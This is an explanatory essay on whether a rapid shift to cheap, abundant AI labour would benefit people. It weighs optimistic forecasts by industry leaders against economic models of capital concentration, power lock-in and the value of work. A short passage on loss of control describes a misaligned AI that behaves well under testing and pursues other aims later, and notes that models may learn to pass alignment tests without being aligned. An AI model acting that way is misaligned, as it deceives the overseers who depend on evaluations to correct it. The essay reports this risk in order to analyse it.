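# Would a Rapid Transition to Abundant AI Be Good or Bad? The Arguments and the Role of Gut Intuition

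## The question and the terms it turns on

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society are at least as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Many of the people who build AI expect it soon. Some expect the change to be quick, with machines doing most of the work people are now paid to do within about a decade or less, at a small fraction of today's cost. People disagree about whether this would be good for those who live through it. Some expect cures, wealth and leisure for everyone, while others expect a few owners or rulers to end up with nearly everything.

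The hope for abundance is older than computers. In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high, and that a working week of about fifteen hours might be enough. He assumed no major wars and no large growth in population, and he said little about who would own the machines. Incomes in rich countries did grow roughly as he predicted, but working hours fell much less, so someone can forecast growth well and still be wrong about how people will live.

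Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives a modern version of the scenario in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The paper first compresses the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The paper then applies the same acceleration to the future. AI takes over the work of human scientists, and the technology one might have expected by 2125 arrives within a decade. Medicine greatly lengthens healthy life. Robots build factories that build more robots, and industrial output doubles every few years, or even every few months.

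Suppose all of this happens by the late 2030s. An optimist sees an economy that could give everyone a life today's billionaires would envy, as Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has argued at length in his essays. A pessimist can accept all of this and ask who would own the robots. Most households live on wages, which would no longer buy them a share of the new output. A government that used machines as soldiers and clerks could rule without its citizens' cooperation. Both readings draw on the same Forethought paper and accept the same machines and growth rate, but they disagree about who would get the output and who would hold power.

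### Likelihood, speed and value

People who argue about such a future tend to conflate three questions: how likely the transition is, how fast it would be, and how good it would be. An economist who thinks full automation is fifty years away might welcome it or dread it, and neither attitude is evidence about when it will come. The hardest disagreements, and the ones that matter most for distribution and politics, are about how good the outcome would be.

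Experts disagree widely on this question. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts their views into three camps. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect the first state or company with AI far beyond human ability to overpower all its rivals. Believers in the extinction doctrine expect AI to advance at much the same pace and become as powerful, but think nobody will be able to control it. Believers in the replacement doctrine expect slower progress and an economy that remains recognisable, and their views of the result range from very hopeful to gloomy. How fast someone expects AI to advance therefore tells you little about whether they look forward to it.

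The argument for expecting a rapid transition rests on how fast AI labor could grow. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the hardware available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends mean the number of AI workers at a given skill level could grow about 25-fold a year, compared with roughly 4% a year for human research effort. In the paper's model, a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to rise about 600-fold, or nearly double each year. Once AI had matched the human research workforce, growth far below 25-fold a year would be enough to achieve this.

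The arithmetic accounts for the thinking that research requires but leaves out most of the waiting. More thinking doesn't shorten drug trials on people, and a laboratory needs equipment as well as ideas. Forethought's researchers accept this and still judge a century of progress in a decade more likely than not, partly because mathematics, computing and simulation could advance quickly while other fields lagged. They see about an even chance that AI will set off a self-sustaining acceleration in its own software. Many economists forecast much slower change.

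As of late 2026, there is strong evidence about what AI can do but little about its economic effects. METR, a research group, tests how long a task AI models can complete on their own, measured by the time it would take a person. According to METR figures cited by Amadori and colleagues, this rose from thirty seconds in March 2023 to fifteen minutes in February 2025. AI agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were still improving fast and had become harder to measure.

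AI companies also use their models to build the next ones. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Mowshowitz (2026) reports that figure in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, as part of a critic's list of complaints against the company. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

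The wider economy has changed much less. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, call the economic effects so far disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. They blame slow adoption and the time firms need to reorganise work around a new tool. If they are right, the small effects so far are weak evidence about the next ten years in either direction.

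### Terms for the economy

Abundant AI means AI labour cheap and plentiful enough to do most of the tasks people are now paid to do. A small firm that now pays a salary for bookkeeping might get it for about the price of its phone bill. AI prices have already fallen a long way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the cost of running GPT-3.5, a leading model of late 2022, as $20 per million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Less than three years later, a better model cost about four cents per million. A transition to abundant AI is rapid if it takes years or about a decade, and slow if it takes several generations.

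Full automation is a stricter condition than abundant AI, because it requires machines to do every paid task at least as well and as cheaply as people. If AI reads the scans and writes the notes in a hospital but a nurse still has to lift the patient, the hospital has abundant AI but is not fully automated. Growiec and colleagues suggest that physical work could take longer to automate than mental work. They also use "transformative AI" more narrowly than usual, for systems that outperform people at every economically valuable task, which is close to full automation. In the usual sense, AI could be transformative by changing society as much as the steam engine did and still leave many jobs that only people can do.

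The difference matters because it affects pay. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to the owners of productive assets such as machines, buildings and software. If a bakery has $100 left after paying for flour and power, and $60 goes to the bakers and $40 to the owner of the shop and ovens, the labour share is 60%. Suppose the owner then installs ovens that need only one baker. The bakery now has $200 left, and the baker gets $20 of it. Income has doubled, but the labour share has fallen to 10%.

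In the model that Growiec and colleagues use, this drop happens only once AI can do all the essential tasks by itself. As long as AI needs people to work with it, human work is the scarce input, so labour keeps a stable share of income however good AI becomes. When AI can do without them, the scarce input is the hardware it runs on, and the share going to the owners of computers and robots climbs towards 100%.

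How much inequality that would produce depends on how many people own the hardware. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. For income, it equals the average gap between two people picked at random, divided by twice the average income. Four people with incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 40 have a Gini coefficient of 0.25. Growiec and colleagues cite figures for the United States of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies. Shares are spread less evenly than the capacity to work, because everyone has one brain to hire out but many people own no shares. If income came to depend on shares instead of work, and nothing else changed, its Gini coefficient would rise towards those for wealth and shares.

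Lock-in is a distribution of power or wealth that becomes very hard to reverse. A bad tax law is not locked in, because the next parliament can repeal it. A dictatorship today is harder to reverse, but it still depends on officers and officials who may desert. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a ruler could use AI to remove that dependence, by staffing the army and civil service with systems trained to stay loyal and copying them unchanged for as long as the regime lasted.

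### What would count as a good outcome

People who call a future good may have quite different tests in mind. One is average income, which is what most growth forecasts measure. Another is the position of the worst off, whatever happens to the average. A third is political freedom, meaning that citizens can criticise, organise against and remove those who govern them. Imagine a country of ten people who each earn 20 and choose their government by vote. Abundant AI could take it to either of these futures:

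- **Future A:** nine people earn 10 each, one earns 910, and all ten still vote.
- **Future B:** all ten receive 40 each from a ruler whom nobody can remove.

In future A, average income rises fivefold to 100 and political freedom survives, but nine people are poorer than before. In future B, average income and the income of the poorest both double, but people lose the vote. Judging which future is better requires deciding how much each test counts, and neither a growth forecast nor the Gini coefficient alone can settle that. If the poorest person's income tripled while the richest person's rose a thousandfold, the Gini coefficient would rise, but someone who cared only about the worst off would still welcome the change.

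The answer also depends on whose lives count, so two people who agree on every probability can still recommend opposite policies. On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters only through its effects on particular people, here those alive now. On an impersonal view, all the people who might exist in future count too. Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the chance that AI kills everyone from 2% to 1%, but would also hold back cures for ten years. An 85-year-old woman would probably be worse off with the delay, because the cures would come too late for her and one percentage point of extra safety is small compared with her ordinary risk of dying. Someone who adds up the interests of everybody now living would have to weigh many people like her against the young, who have time to wait. On the impersonal view, extinction also prevents every later generation from existing, so a one-point cut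 in the risk can outweigh many missed cures.

### Three ways it could go badly

The inequality economist Branko Milanovic complains that writing on AI mixes all its possible effects together. His *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI* (2026) separates an economic strand about capital's growing share and displaced workers, a political strand about the beliefs and ambitions of the industry's founders, and a philosophical strand that includes the fear that autonomous machines will eliminate people. These correspond fairly well to three bad outcomes: concentrated wealth, concentrated power and loss of control.

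Wealth is concentrated when a few people own the assets that produce nearly all income. This can happen in a working democracy, as in Future A, and voters could then tax the owners. Power is concentrated when a small group gains control of the economy or the state and others cannot hold it to account. This can happen even if everyone has a comfortable income, as in Future B. Milanovic illustrates the difference with two policies. A state could give every citizen shares in the leading AI companies, or it could nationalise the companies and pay out the profits. He expects the two policies to have similar effects on incomes, but only nationalisation would put the companies under outside control. Either kind of concentration can lead to the other, since the wealthy can buy influence and rulers can seize property.

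Loss of control would result from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Developers now correct bad behaviour when they notice it, but a sufficiently capable system might behave well during tests and act on other aims later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the expected harm from known misalignment as low and calls severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment very unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published the most direct outside check in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities and little to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".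 Their review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it, though it made no redactions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains that a firmer verdict is difficult because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system would try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to pass them. Limited ability also becomes a weaker reason for reassurance as models improve, and in a rapid transition evaluators would have little time to find a better one.

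## The case that rapid abundance would be good

Optimists argue that AI would make skilled thinking cheap. Since research is largely skilled thinking, discoveries would come faster, including cures and better ways of making things. AI and robots would also take over the routine work that goes into every product, from design to delivery. Prices would fall, and people with small incomes could afford more.

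A pensioner with $1,500 a month might spend $500 on rent and $1,000 on food, care, repairs and other things whose cost is mostly labour. If machines cut the price of those things by four-fifths, they cost her $200 and she has $800 a month to spare. Her rent could rise, though, because machines can't make more land in the middle of her town, and if her neighbours also have $800 to spare, some of them will offer her landlord more for her home. Low prices are also little use to a bookkeeper who loses her salary and has no other income. Most optimists therefore propose a payment from the state as well.

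Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) that robots could lower prices because labour is the main cost at many stages of production. For a buyer who already owns the land, he wrote, a house that robots build from local materials with solar power should cost little more than the hire of the robots.

### A century of medicine in ten years

The most detailed optimistic forecast is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). It covers the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", which he defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer.

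Amodei expects a large transformation, but not an overnight one. Like Forethought's researchers, he accepts that experiments take time, and he lists other limits. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Even a far better mind could forecast chaotic systems only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and governments also slow change, and the laws of physics can't be broken. Amodei thinks AI could loosen some of these limits over time, for instance by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires an animal experiment.

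His central estimate is about biology, a field he once worked in. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and most of these discoveries are tools, such as gene editing or cheap genome sequencing. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years. He doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one, because some experiments have to follow others.

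The tenfold figure is an informed guess, as he acknowledges, but his reasons for it are suggestive. The same few people make many of the discoveries, which points to skill more than luck. Biologists knew about the bacterial system behind CRISPR gene editing from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. Many discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them in parallel. However, repeated success could also reflect better laboratories and easier funding, and missed opportunities are much easier to see afterwards.

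Amodei argues that clinical trials need not delay new treatments as much as they do now. He says they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge samples to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months because the effect was large. He expects about a year per drug for treatments that work that well. Trefethen and Dattani, who follow a medicine from discovery to delivery in their podcast *Hard Drugs*, are more cautious. They think AI could speed up parts of the process but would still be limited by biology, data and economics.

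| Area | What Amodei thinks possible within 5–10 years of powerful AI | The limit he admits |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Worldwide eradication depends on poverty and access |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases down by 95% or more | Some rare cancers would probably persist |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention by fairly simple means | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
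| Mental illness | Cures or very effective treatment for most conditions | Conditions rooted in brain structure are harder |
| Lifespan | A doubling, to about 150 years | Nobody could confirm it within the period |
| Health in the poorest countries | About half of the benefits arrive | It would take a huge effort by aid workers, donors and governments |
| Growth in developing countries | 20% a year | A "dream scenario", not the default |

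Some of these forecasts go beyond the trends he bases them on. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, a century of progress would cut them by about 87%, and a 95% cut would take nearly 150 years. The lifespan forecast extends a twentieth-century rise in life expectancy from about 40 to 75, but most of that rise came from saving children, and slowing ageing is a different problem, as he acknowledges. Even if he is wrong about both cancer and lifespan, a world with far less infection, depression and dementia would be a very large gain that people of almost any politics would welcome.

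He is less sure about poverty. Income per head is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States. Several East Asian economies grew by around 10% a year in the late twentieth century, and he hopes that AI advice to governments could repeat this while cheap new technology added another 10%. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income in five to ten years. Growth of 20% a year turns $2,000 into about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, and only the second figure is close to China's level. If the population also grows by 2.5% a year, income per head after ten years is under $10,000. He also lists corruption, weak institutions and people who refuse new treatments as obstacles, along with automation, which could close the usual route out of poverty for countries that have yet to industrialise.

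Amodei is least confident about politics. He sees no strong reason to think AI will advance democracy or peace as he thinks it will advance health, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance. He wants a coalition of democracies to secure the supply of advanced chips, keep them from rivals, gain a military lead, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that join. He also hopes for fairer courts within each country, AI that dissidents can use and censors can't block, and an assistant that gets people every public service they are entitled to. He calls these ideas vague and possibly utopian, and says the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

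### What Amodei added about danger

Fifteen months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote about what could go wrong. He imagines 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in one place in about 2027. He worries about loss of control, concentrated power and concentrated wealth, and also that terrorists could get the newcomers' help and that the world could change fast enough to cause other damage. He still thinks the odds of getting through are good if people act decisively.

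The essay's most important addition is its section on work. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, though he agrees that this had probably not begun when he wrote the essay. The usual reply is that workers have always found new kinds of work. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and their descendants found jobs in factories and offices. Amodei gives several reasons to expect a harder adjustment this time. AI is improving faster than people can retrain. It affects finance, law and consulting at once, so a graduate shut out of one can't easily turn to another, and it will probably be good at whatever new jobs appear. It also seems to be overtaking less able workers before more able ones, which could leave people of lower intellectual ability as an "underclass" with very low pay or none.

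He also changed his mind about how long people could earn a living from the work AI can't do well. In 2024 he expected that if AI did 90% of a job, people would do ten times as much of the remaining 10% and earn more. In 2026 he points out that developers now find AI's weaknesses and fix them through training, often within months. He had already accepted in 2024 that AI would eventually become too good and too cheap for human work to keep its value, so he has mainly changed his estimate of how soon that will happen.

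Amodei's second economic worry is concentrated wealth. With growth of 10% to 20% a year, he imagines AI and chip companies worth about $30 trillion and personal fortunes in the trillions. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of the American economy in his day, which would be $600 billion now. Amodei put Elon Musk's wealth at about $700 billion in January, before most of AI's economic effects. He fears that citizens would lose their influence over governments if the economy no longer depended on them. His remedies include better data on job losses, philanthropy (he and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth) and progressive taxes, all of which he describes as ways to gain time. Fortune (2026) reports that he was also "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power a few AI companies had already gathered.

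Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if powerful AI arrives, growth will come very easily, but spreading the wealth and keeping political freedom will be hard. Patel pressed him on poor countries, which have usually caught up by offering cheap labour to foreign investors. That route closes once labour stops being scarce, so Patel asked whether the plan was to rely on charity from whoever got rich. Amodei preferred growth inside those countries, through data centres in Africa and AI-driven drug companies with local founders. His answer is thin because he gives no reason why investors would put such businesses in poor countries once they no longer needed the workers.

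### Altman, Musk and Khosla

Other industry leaders make larger promises with less explanation. Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, proposes a "universal high income", government payments large enough for everyone to live well. In a post on 17 April, he called federal cheques the best answer to unemployment caused by AI and said they would not cause inflation, because machines would increase output by far more than the government increased the money supply (Washington Times, 2026). He repeated the proposal at the White House in September.

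The reasoning about inflation holds if output grows faster than spending. But the supply of some goods, such as housing, may grow too late. Office workers could need cheques years before robots are building cheap houses, and the extra money would then push up the price of the same number of homes. Widerquist (2026), in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, calls the prediction possible but naive and "wishful thinking". Musk also hasn't said how large the cheques would be or whom the government would tax to pay for them.

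Altman has supported a basic income too, and has suggested "universal basic compute", in which each person would receive a share of AI capacity to use or sell. A family could run its own AI workers with its share or rent the capacity to a business. Unlike a fixed cash payment, the share would rise and fall in value with the demand for AI.

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, gives the fullest account of the three in *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* (2024). He expects that over about 25 years AI will eliminate most jobs, meaning work people must do to support themselves. He also expects free doctors and tutors for everyone, and perhaps a three-day working week in the meantime. If growth rose from 2% to 5% a year, he writes, governments could build funds like Norway's oil fund to pay for the transition. Over 25 years, that faster growth would make the economy about twice as large as it would otherwise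 be, which is much less than Amodei expects.

Khosla accepts that without strong policy, a small elite could thrive while everyone else struggled. He trusts voters to prevent this because, he says, Western capitalism exists "by permission of democracy", and because he expects many competing AIs, owned by companies that answer to customers and shareholders. His argument depends on voters keeping their power after employers have stopped needing them, which the pessimists doubt will happen.

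All of these men have money at stake. Altman and Amodei sell AI, Khosla's firm invests in it, and Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”* points out how much Musk would earn if his company's Optimus robots replaced human workers. A forecast of abundance helps raise capital and may soften opposition to job losses. Semafor's *Progressives skeptical of tech billionaires’ UBI support* (2026) reports that left-wing members of the House of Representatives doubted whether Musk and Altman meant what they said about basic income. Amodei himself had said that companies that talk up AI's benefits can sound like propagandists, and he gave this as one reason for talking mostly about risks. But a warning that a product could replace half of all junior office workers also advertises the product. The forecasts may still be true, but these interests are a reason to give more weight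 to claims that people without a stake also make.

### Optimists without a company to sell

L Rudolf L and Florence (2024), in *Positive visions for AI*, describe a similar future but argue for it differently. They suggest that AI could take over paperwork and housework, which few people would miss, and that it could make agreements easier to reach. A job seeker can't read every vacancy in the world and an employer can't interview every candidate, but their AI agents could search all the possibilities and negotiate the details. Two governments in a dispute over territory could have their agents look for a settlement that both preferred to war.

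Their main argument for growth is a comparison of 142 countries, in which average life satisfaction has a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of income per head. On this scale, a rise from $2,000 to $4,000 goes with about as much extra satisfaction as a rise from $50,000 to $100,000. If the relation is causal, growth that reached the poor would do an enormous amount of good, while another doubling for a billionaire would add little to the world's total. The correlation doesn't show causation, though, because rich countries also tend to have better government and better health, and most of their citizens have jobs.

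L Rudolf L and Florence think it was lucky that industrialisation made a nation's power depend on a large, educated and prosperous middle class. They don't know whether this would also be true in an AI economy, and including that warning makes their case more credible.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026) sorts many such proposals into groups. In one group, abundance makes people cooperate because, when everyone's share is growing fast, fighting for a larger one is not worth the risk. This works only if people care more about what they have than about how they rank, if defence is easier than attack, and if nobody becomes strong enough to dictate terms before abundance arrives. The survey's main criticism is that most visions describe the end state but not the dangerous years before it. It also criticises the common promise to "cure cancer, solve energy" for leaving out goods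 that stay scarce however rich everyone gets, such as a house on the best street or a place at the top of a profession. In *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, Lehman and Ngo would judge AI by how people's lives go, which avoids treating output as the goal.

### Expert help for everyone

A rich family today can have a doctor who answers the phone at night, a private tutor, an accountant and a good lawyer, while a poor family usually has none of these. If AI gave comparable help for a few cents, the poor family would gain much more, because the rich one already had it. On this argument, AI would reduce inequality even if nobody redistributed any money.

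L Rudolf L and Florence apply it to schooling, citing an old finding that one-to-one human tutoring raises results by two standard deviations, which would lift an average pupil above about 98% of the class. Later research has found much smaller gains. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2020), in *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning*, pooled 96 randomised trials and found an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil past about 64% of the class. This is still one of the larger effects in education research, but an AI tutor that matched it would not make average pupils exceptional.

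Evidence on AI at work is encouraging but limited. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, reviews several studies in which weaker workers gained most from AI. In one, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave professional writing tasks to 453 graduates and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT finished about 40% sooner and produced better work, and the gap between strong and weak writers narrowed. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. Problems solved per hour rose by 15% on average, with large gains among new and less skilled agents and almost none among the best. As Ruan notes, these were bounded tasks over short periods, and neither study shows what happens to pay. Among firms, however, growth from AI has been concentrated in the larger ones.

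General advice seems to help people who can already judge it. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis and colleagues gave several hundred small-business owners in Kenya an AI mentor over WhatsApp, a setup very close to the one in the equaliser argument. The mentor made no difference on average, but owners who had been doing well improved by around 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse, apparently because they sought advice on harder problems. The design of the tool also matters. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues tested AI help in mathematics on nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice sessions, but once they lost access they scored 17% worse than pupils who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead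 of answers largely prevented this drop. These tools used models far weaker than those of late 2026, and a better mentor might well have helped the struggling owners too.

The argument is strongest for help that involves no opponent, such as a diagnosis or an explanation of a benefit form. It is weaker in a dispute, where a tenant is better off with a free AI lawyer than with none, but the landlord can afford more computing power and a longer case. At work, the equalising effect lasts only while AI assists people. An assistant that can bring a novice up to an expert's standard is close to being able to do the work alone, and Amodei expects AI to replace less able workers first.

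### Plenty without needed work

Even if the optimists are right about medicine and prices, and everyone gets a comfortable income, many people would still object to a life in which nobody needs their work. They fear idleness and, perhaps more, the loss of a place in the world. Amodei replies that most people are not the best at anything and don't mind. He enjoys swimming and video games, which produce nothing of economic value, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from other people. His reply is reasonable, but he has an unusually interesting job, and there is better evidence on the question.

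Losing a job does harm people. *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined 237 cross-sectional studies and 87 longitudinal ones. About 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of those with jobs. People's mental health worsened when they lost work and recovered when they found it again, so the lower chance of people with psychological problems having a job does not explain the whole gap.

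Part of the harm of unemployment comes from losing things other than money. In the early 1930s Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large factory had closed. Loans from the village library fell by about half, though the researchers had expected people with so much free time to read more. Men walked more slowly and struggled to say what they had done all day. Jahoda later argued that a job gives people a timetable, company, a shared purpose and social status, whether or not they enjoy it. Ruan gives a similar list and concludes that a society without paid work would have to replace each of these separately.

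The most direct test is *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam et al., 2022), which randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in a camp in Bangladesh to a weekly payment, the same payment for simple work, or a comparison group. Paid work improved their mental wellbeing substantially more than the money alone. When offered a further period of work without pay, 66% of the workers were willing to take it. The refugees had little else to do and could not legally take ordinary jobs, so the result probably overstates what work would be worth to people with money, freedom and good alternatives.

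Social standing depends on what other people are doing. *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Clark, 2003) found in British survey data that unemployment hurt people less where more of those around them were also out of work. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found that unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they retired and no longer counted as unemployed, though their days and incomes changed little. If everyone stopped working at once, much of the shame of being out of work should therefore fade. People would still lose the routine and company that work gave them, and that loss could be worse because their friends and relatives would have lost theirs too.

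Large trials of cash payments address a different worry, that people with a guaranteed income would stop doing useful things. In the biggest American trial, which Altman helped to fund, Vivalt and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. Those who got the larger payment worked one to two hours a week less than the others and spent most of the extra time on leisure. A companion study found that their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but the benefit then disappeared. Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month for two years, with no duty to look for work. They worked about six days a year more than the comparison group. They also rated their lives higher, at 7.3 out of 10 against 6.8, although fewer than a third of them answered the survey.

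Neither trial comes close to a world without work. The payments were temporary and too small for most people to live on, and the recipients' friends, employers and neighbours carried on as before. A trial in rural Kenya by the charity GiveDirectly comes closer in one respect, because every adult in a chosen village received the money, about 75 cents a day, and in some villages the payments are to last twelve years. Banerjee and colleagues (2023) found no fall in the total amount of work after two years. People moved from working for others to running small businesses. They could do so because their work still had economic value, which full automation would remove. So the trials make it unlikely that a modest income makes people idle, but they provide very little evidence about what people would do if work no longer paid.

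The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers that harder case in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He assumes that technology has advanced about as far as it can and that humanity has solved its political problems. People would then no longer be needed as workers. He calls this shallow redundancy and thinks a culture that educated its children for leisure could cope with it. Deep redundancy is more disturbing because it removes the practical reasons for much of what people do in their free time. You don't need to exercise if a pill keeps you fit, or to learn a language if a machine can put it in your head, and a robot might look after your children better than you do.

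Bostrom's reply has five parts. First, life could simply feel wonderful, and a technology able to change the brain could remove boredom. Second, those feelings could attach to things worth attending to, such as beauty or understanding. Third, people could stay active and do things for their own sake. Fourth, they could find purpose by setting themselves goals that only their own effort can meet, like a climber who refuses to take the helicopter. Fifth, some purposes would survive because they depend on other people. A machine can't take your place if a friend wants a song from you, or if honoring a tradition means taking part yourself. He accepts that people would less often be needed in the ordinary way, and he doesn't claim that games fully make up for it.

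Chess gives his fourth point some support. Computers have beaten the world champion since 1997, and millions of people still play, compete and care about who wins. Chess also shows how status could survive, since players rank one another without reference to the machines. But most players also have a job, a school or a family that depends on them, and few have had to get their whole sense of worth from the game. Bostrom's answer is also meant for a society that has already finished the transition. A 50-year-old accountant who loses her job in the third year of it would have the money, if the cheques arrived, but she would be out of work while her neighbours still had jobs.

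## The case that the gains would go to those who own capital

Most optimistic forecasts assume that people who lose their wages will get money from somewhere else. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that if that doesn't happen, almost all income will go to the owners of capital once machines can replace workers, and the richest and most patient owners will end up with almost all of the capital.

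The title refers to *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), in which the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. He wrote that the rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. They ask how income would be distributed after full automation if governments did nothing to spread the gains, without forecasting when it will arrive.

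### Why more machines have meant higher wages

A carpenter gets little use from a third hammer. If the owners of hammers keep buying more, they have to rent each one out for less, while carpenters become scarce relative to hammers and can charge more. Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert in which a few people own all the oases. If the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but the price falls so much that their combined income drops, and everyone else gets cheap water.

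Whether this happens depends on how easily capital can take the place of labour. Economists often describe this with a production function:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is the weight of capital, between 0 and 1. The exponent r determines the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1 − r), which measures how strongly firms switch between capital and labour when their relative prices change. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 5% more machinery per worker when s is 0.5, and about 20% more when s is 2.

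The capital share is aK^r divided by the sum in the square brackets. When s is below 1, accumulating capital lowers this share, and economists call capital a gross complement to labour. When s is above 1, accumulating capital raises the share, and capital is a gross substitute.

Suppose a is 1/3, there is one unit of labour, and capital grows from 1 unit to 100 while nothing else changes:

| | K = 1 | K = 100, s = 0.5 | K = 100, s = 2 | K = 100, perfect substitutes |
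|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1.49 | 16 | 34 |
| Capital share | 33% | 0.5% | 83% | 98% |
| Wage | 0.67 | 1.49 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| Total income of capital owners | 0.33 | 0.007 | 13.3 | 33.3 |

With s = 0.5, r is −1, so when capital grows a hundredfold, its term in the formula shrinks from 1/3 to 1/300 while labour's stays at 2/3. The owners' income falls by about 98% and the wage more than doubles. With s = 2, r is 0.5, and capital's term grows from 1/3 to 10/3. The owners' income rises fortyfold and labour's share falls from 67% to 17%. The wage still quadruples because output grows sixteenfold, so wages can rise even as labour's share falls, though workers would be much poorer than the owners.

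The evidence suggests s has been below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. The capital share in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, although one American measure recently reached 44%. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour, which makes sense only if labour is the bottleneck. If robots could do the same job as workers, a firm with a hundred workers and a thousand robots would gain ten times as much from a 1% improvement in the robots as from a 1% improvement in the workers.

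Robot carpenters would change this, because each new hammer could come with a robot to use it. But if some essential step still needed a person, demand for that step would increase sharply, and labour's share of income could even rise.

### When wages would fall

In the formula above, adding capital never lowers the wage, and if capital is a perfect substitute for labor, the wage doesn't change. The wage can fall only if machines take over work that only people could do before, which changes the formula itself. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model this by dividing all work into small tasks of differing complexity. People can do every task, and machines can do those below a certain level of complexity, which rises as computing improves. The economy needs all the tasks, so whoever does the scarce ones earns well.

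Automation then raises wages by making the economy more productive, which increases demand for the tasks that still need people, but it also lowers them by crowding the same number of workers into fewer tasks. The first effect is stronger early on and the second is stronger later. In one of the paper's examples, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85% by the time machines can do 91%. At that point ten units of capital cover ten-elevenths of the tasks and one unit of labour covers the other eleventh, so labour is no scarcer than capital and earns no more per unit. Wages in this example rise until machines can do most tasks, so good wage figures in the early years of AI would be weak evidence about later wages.

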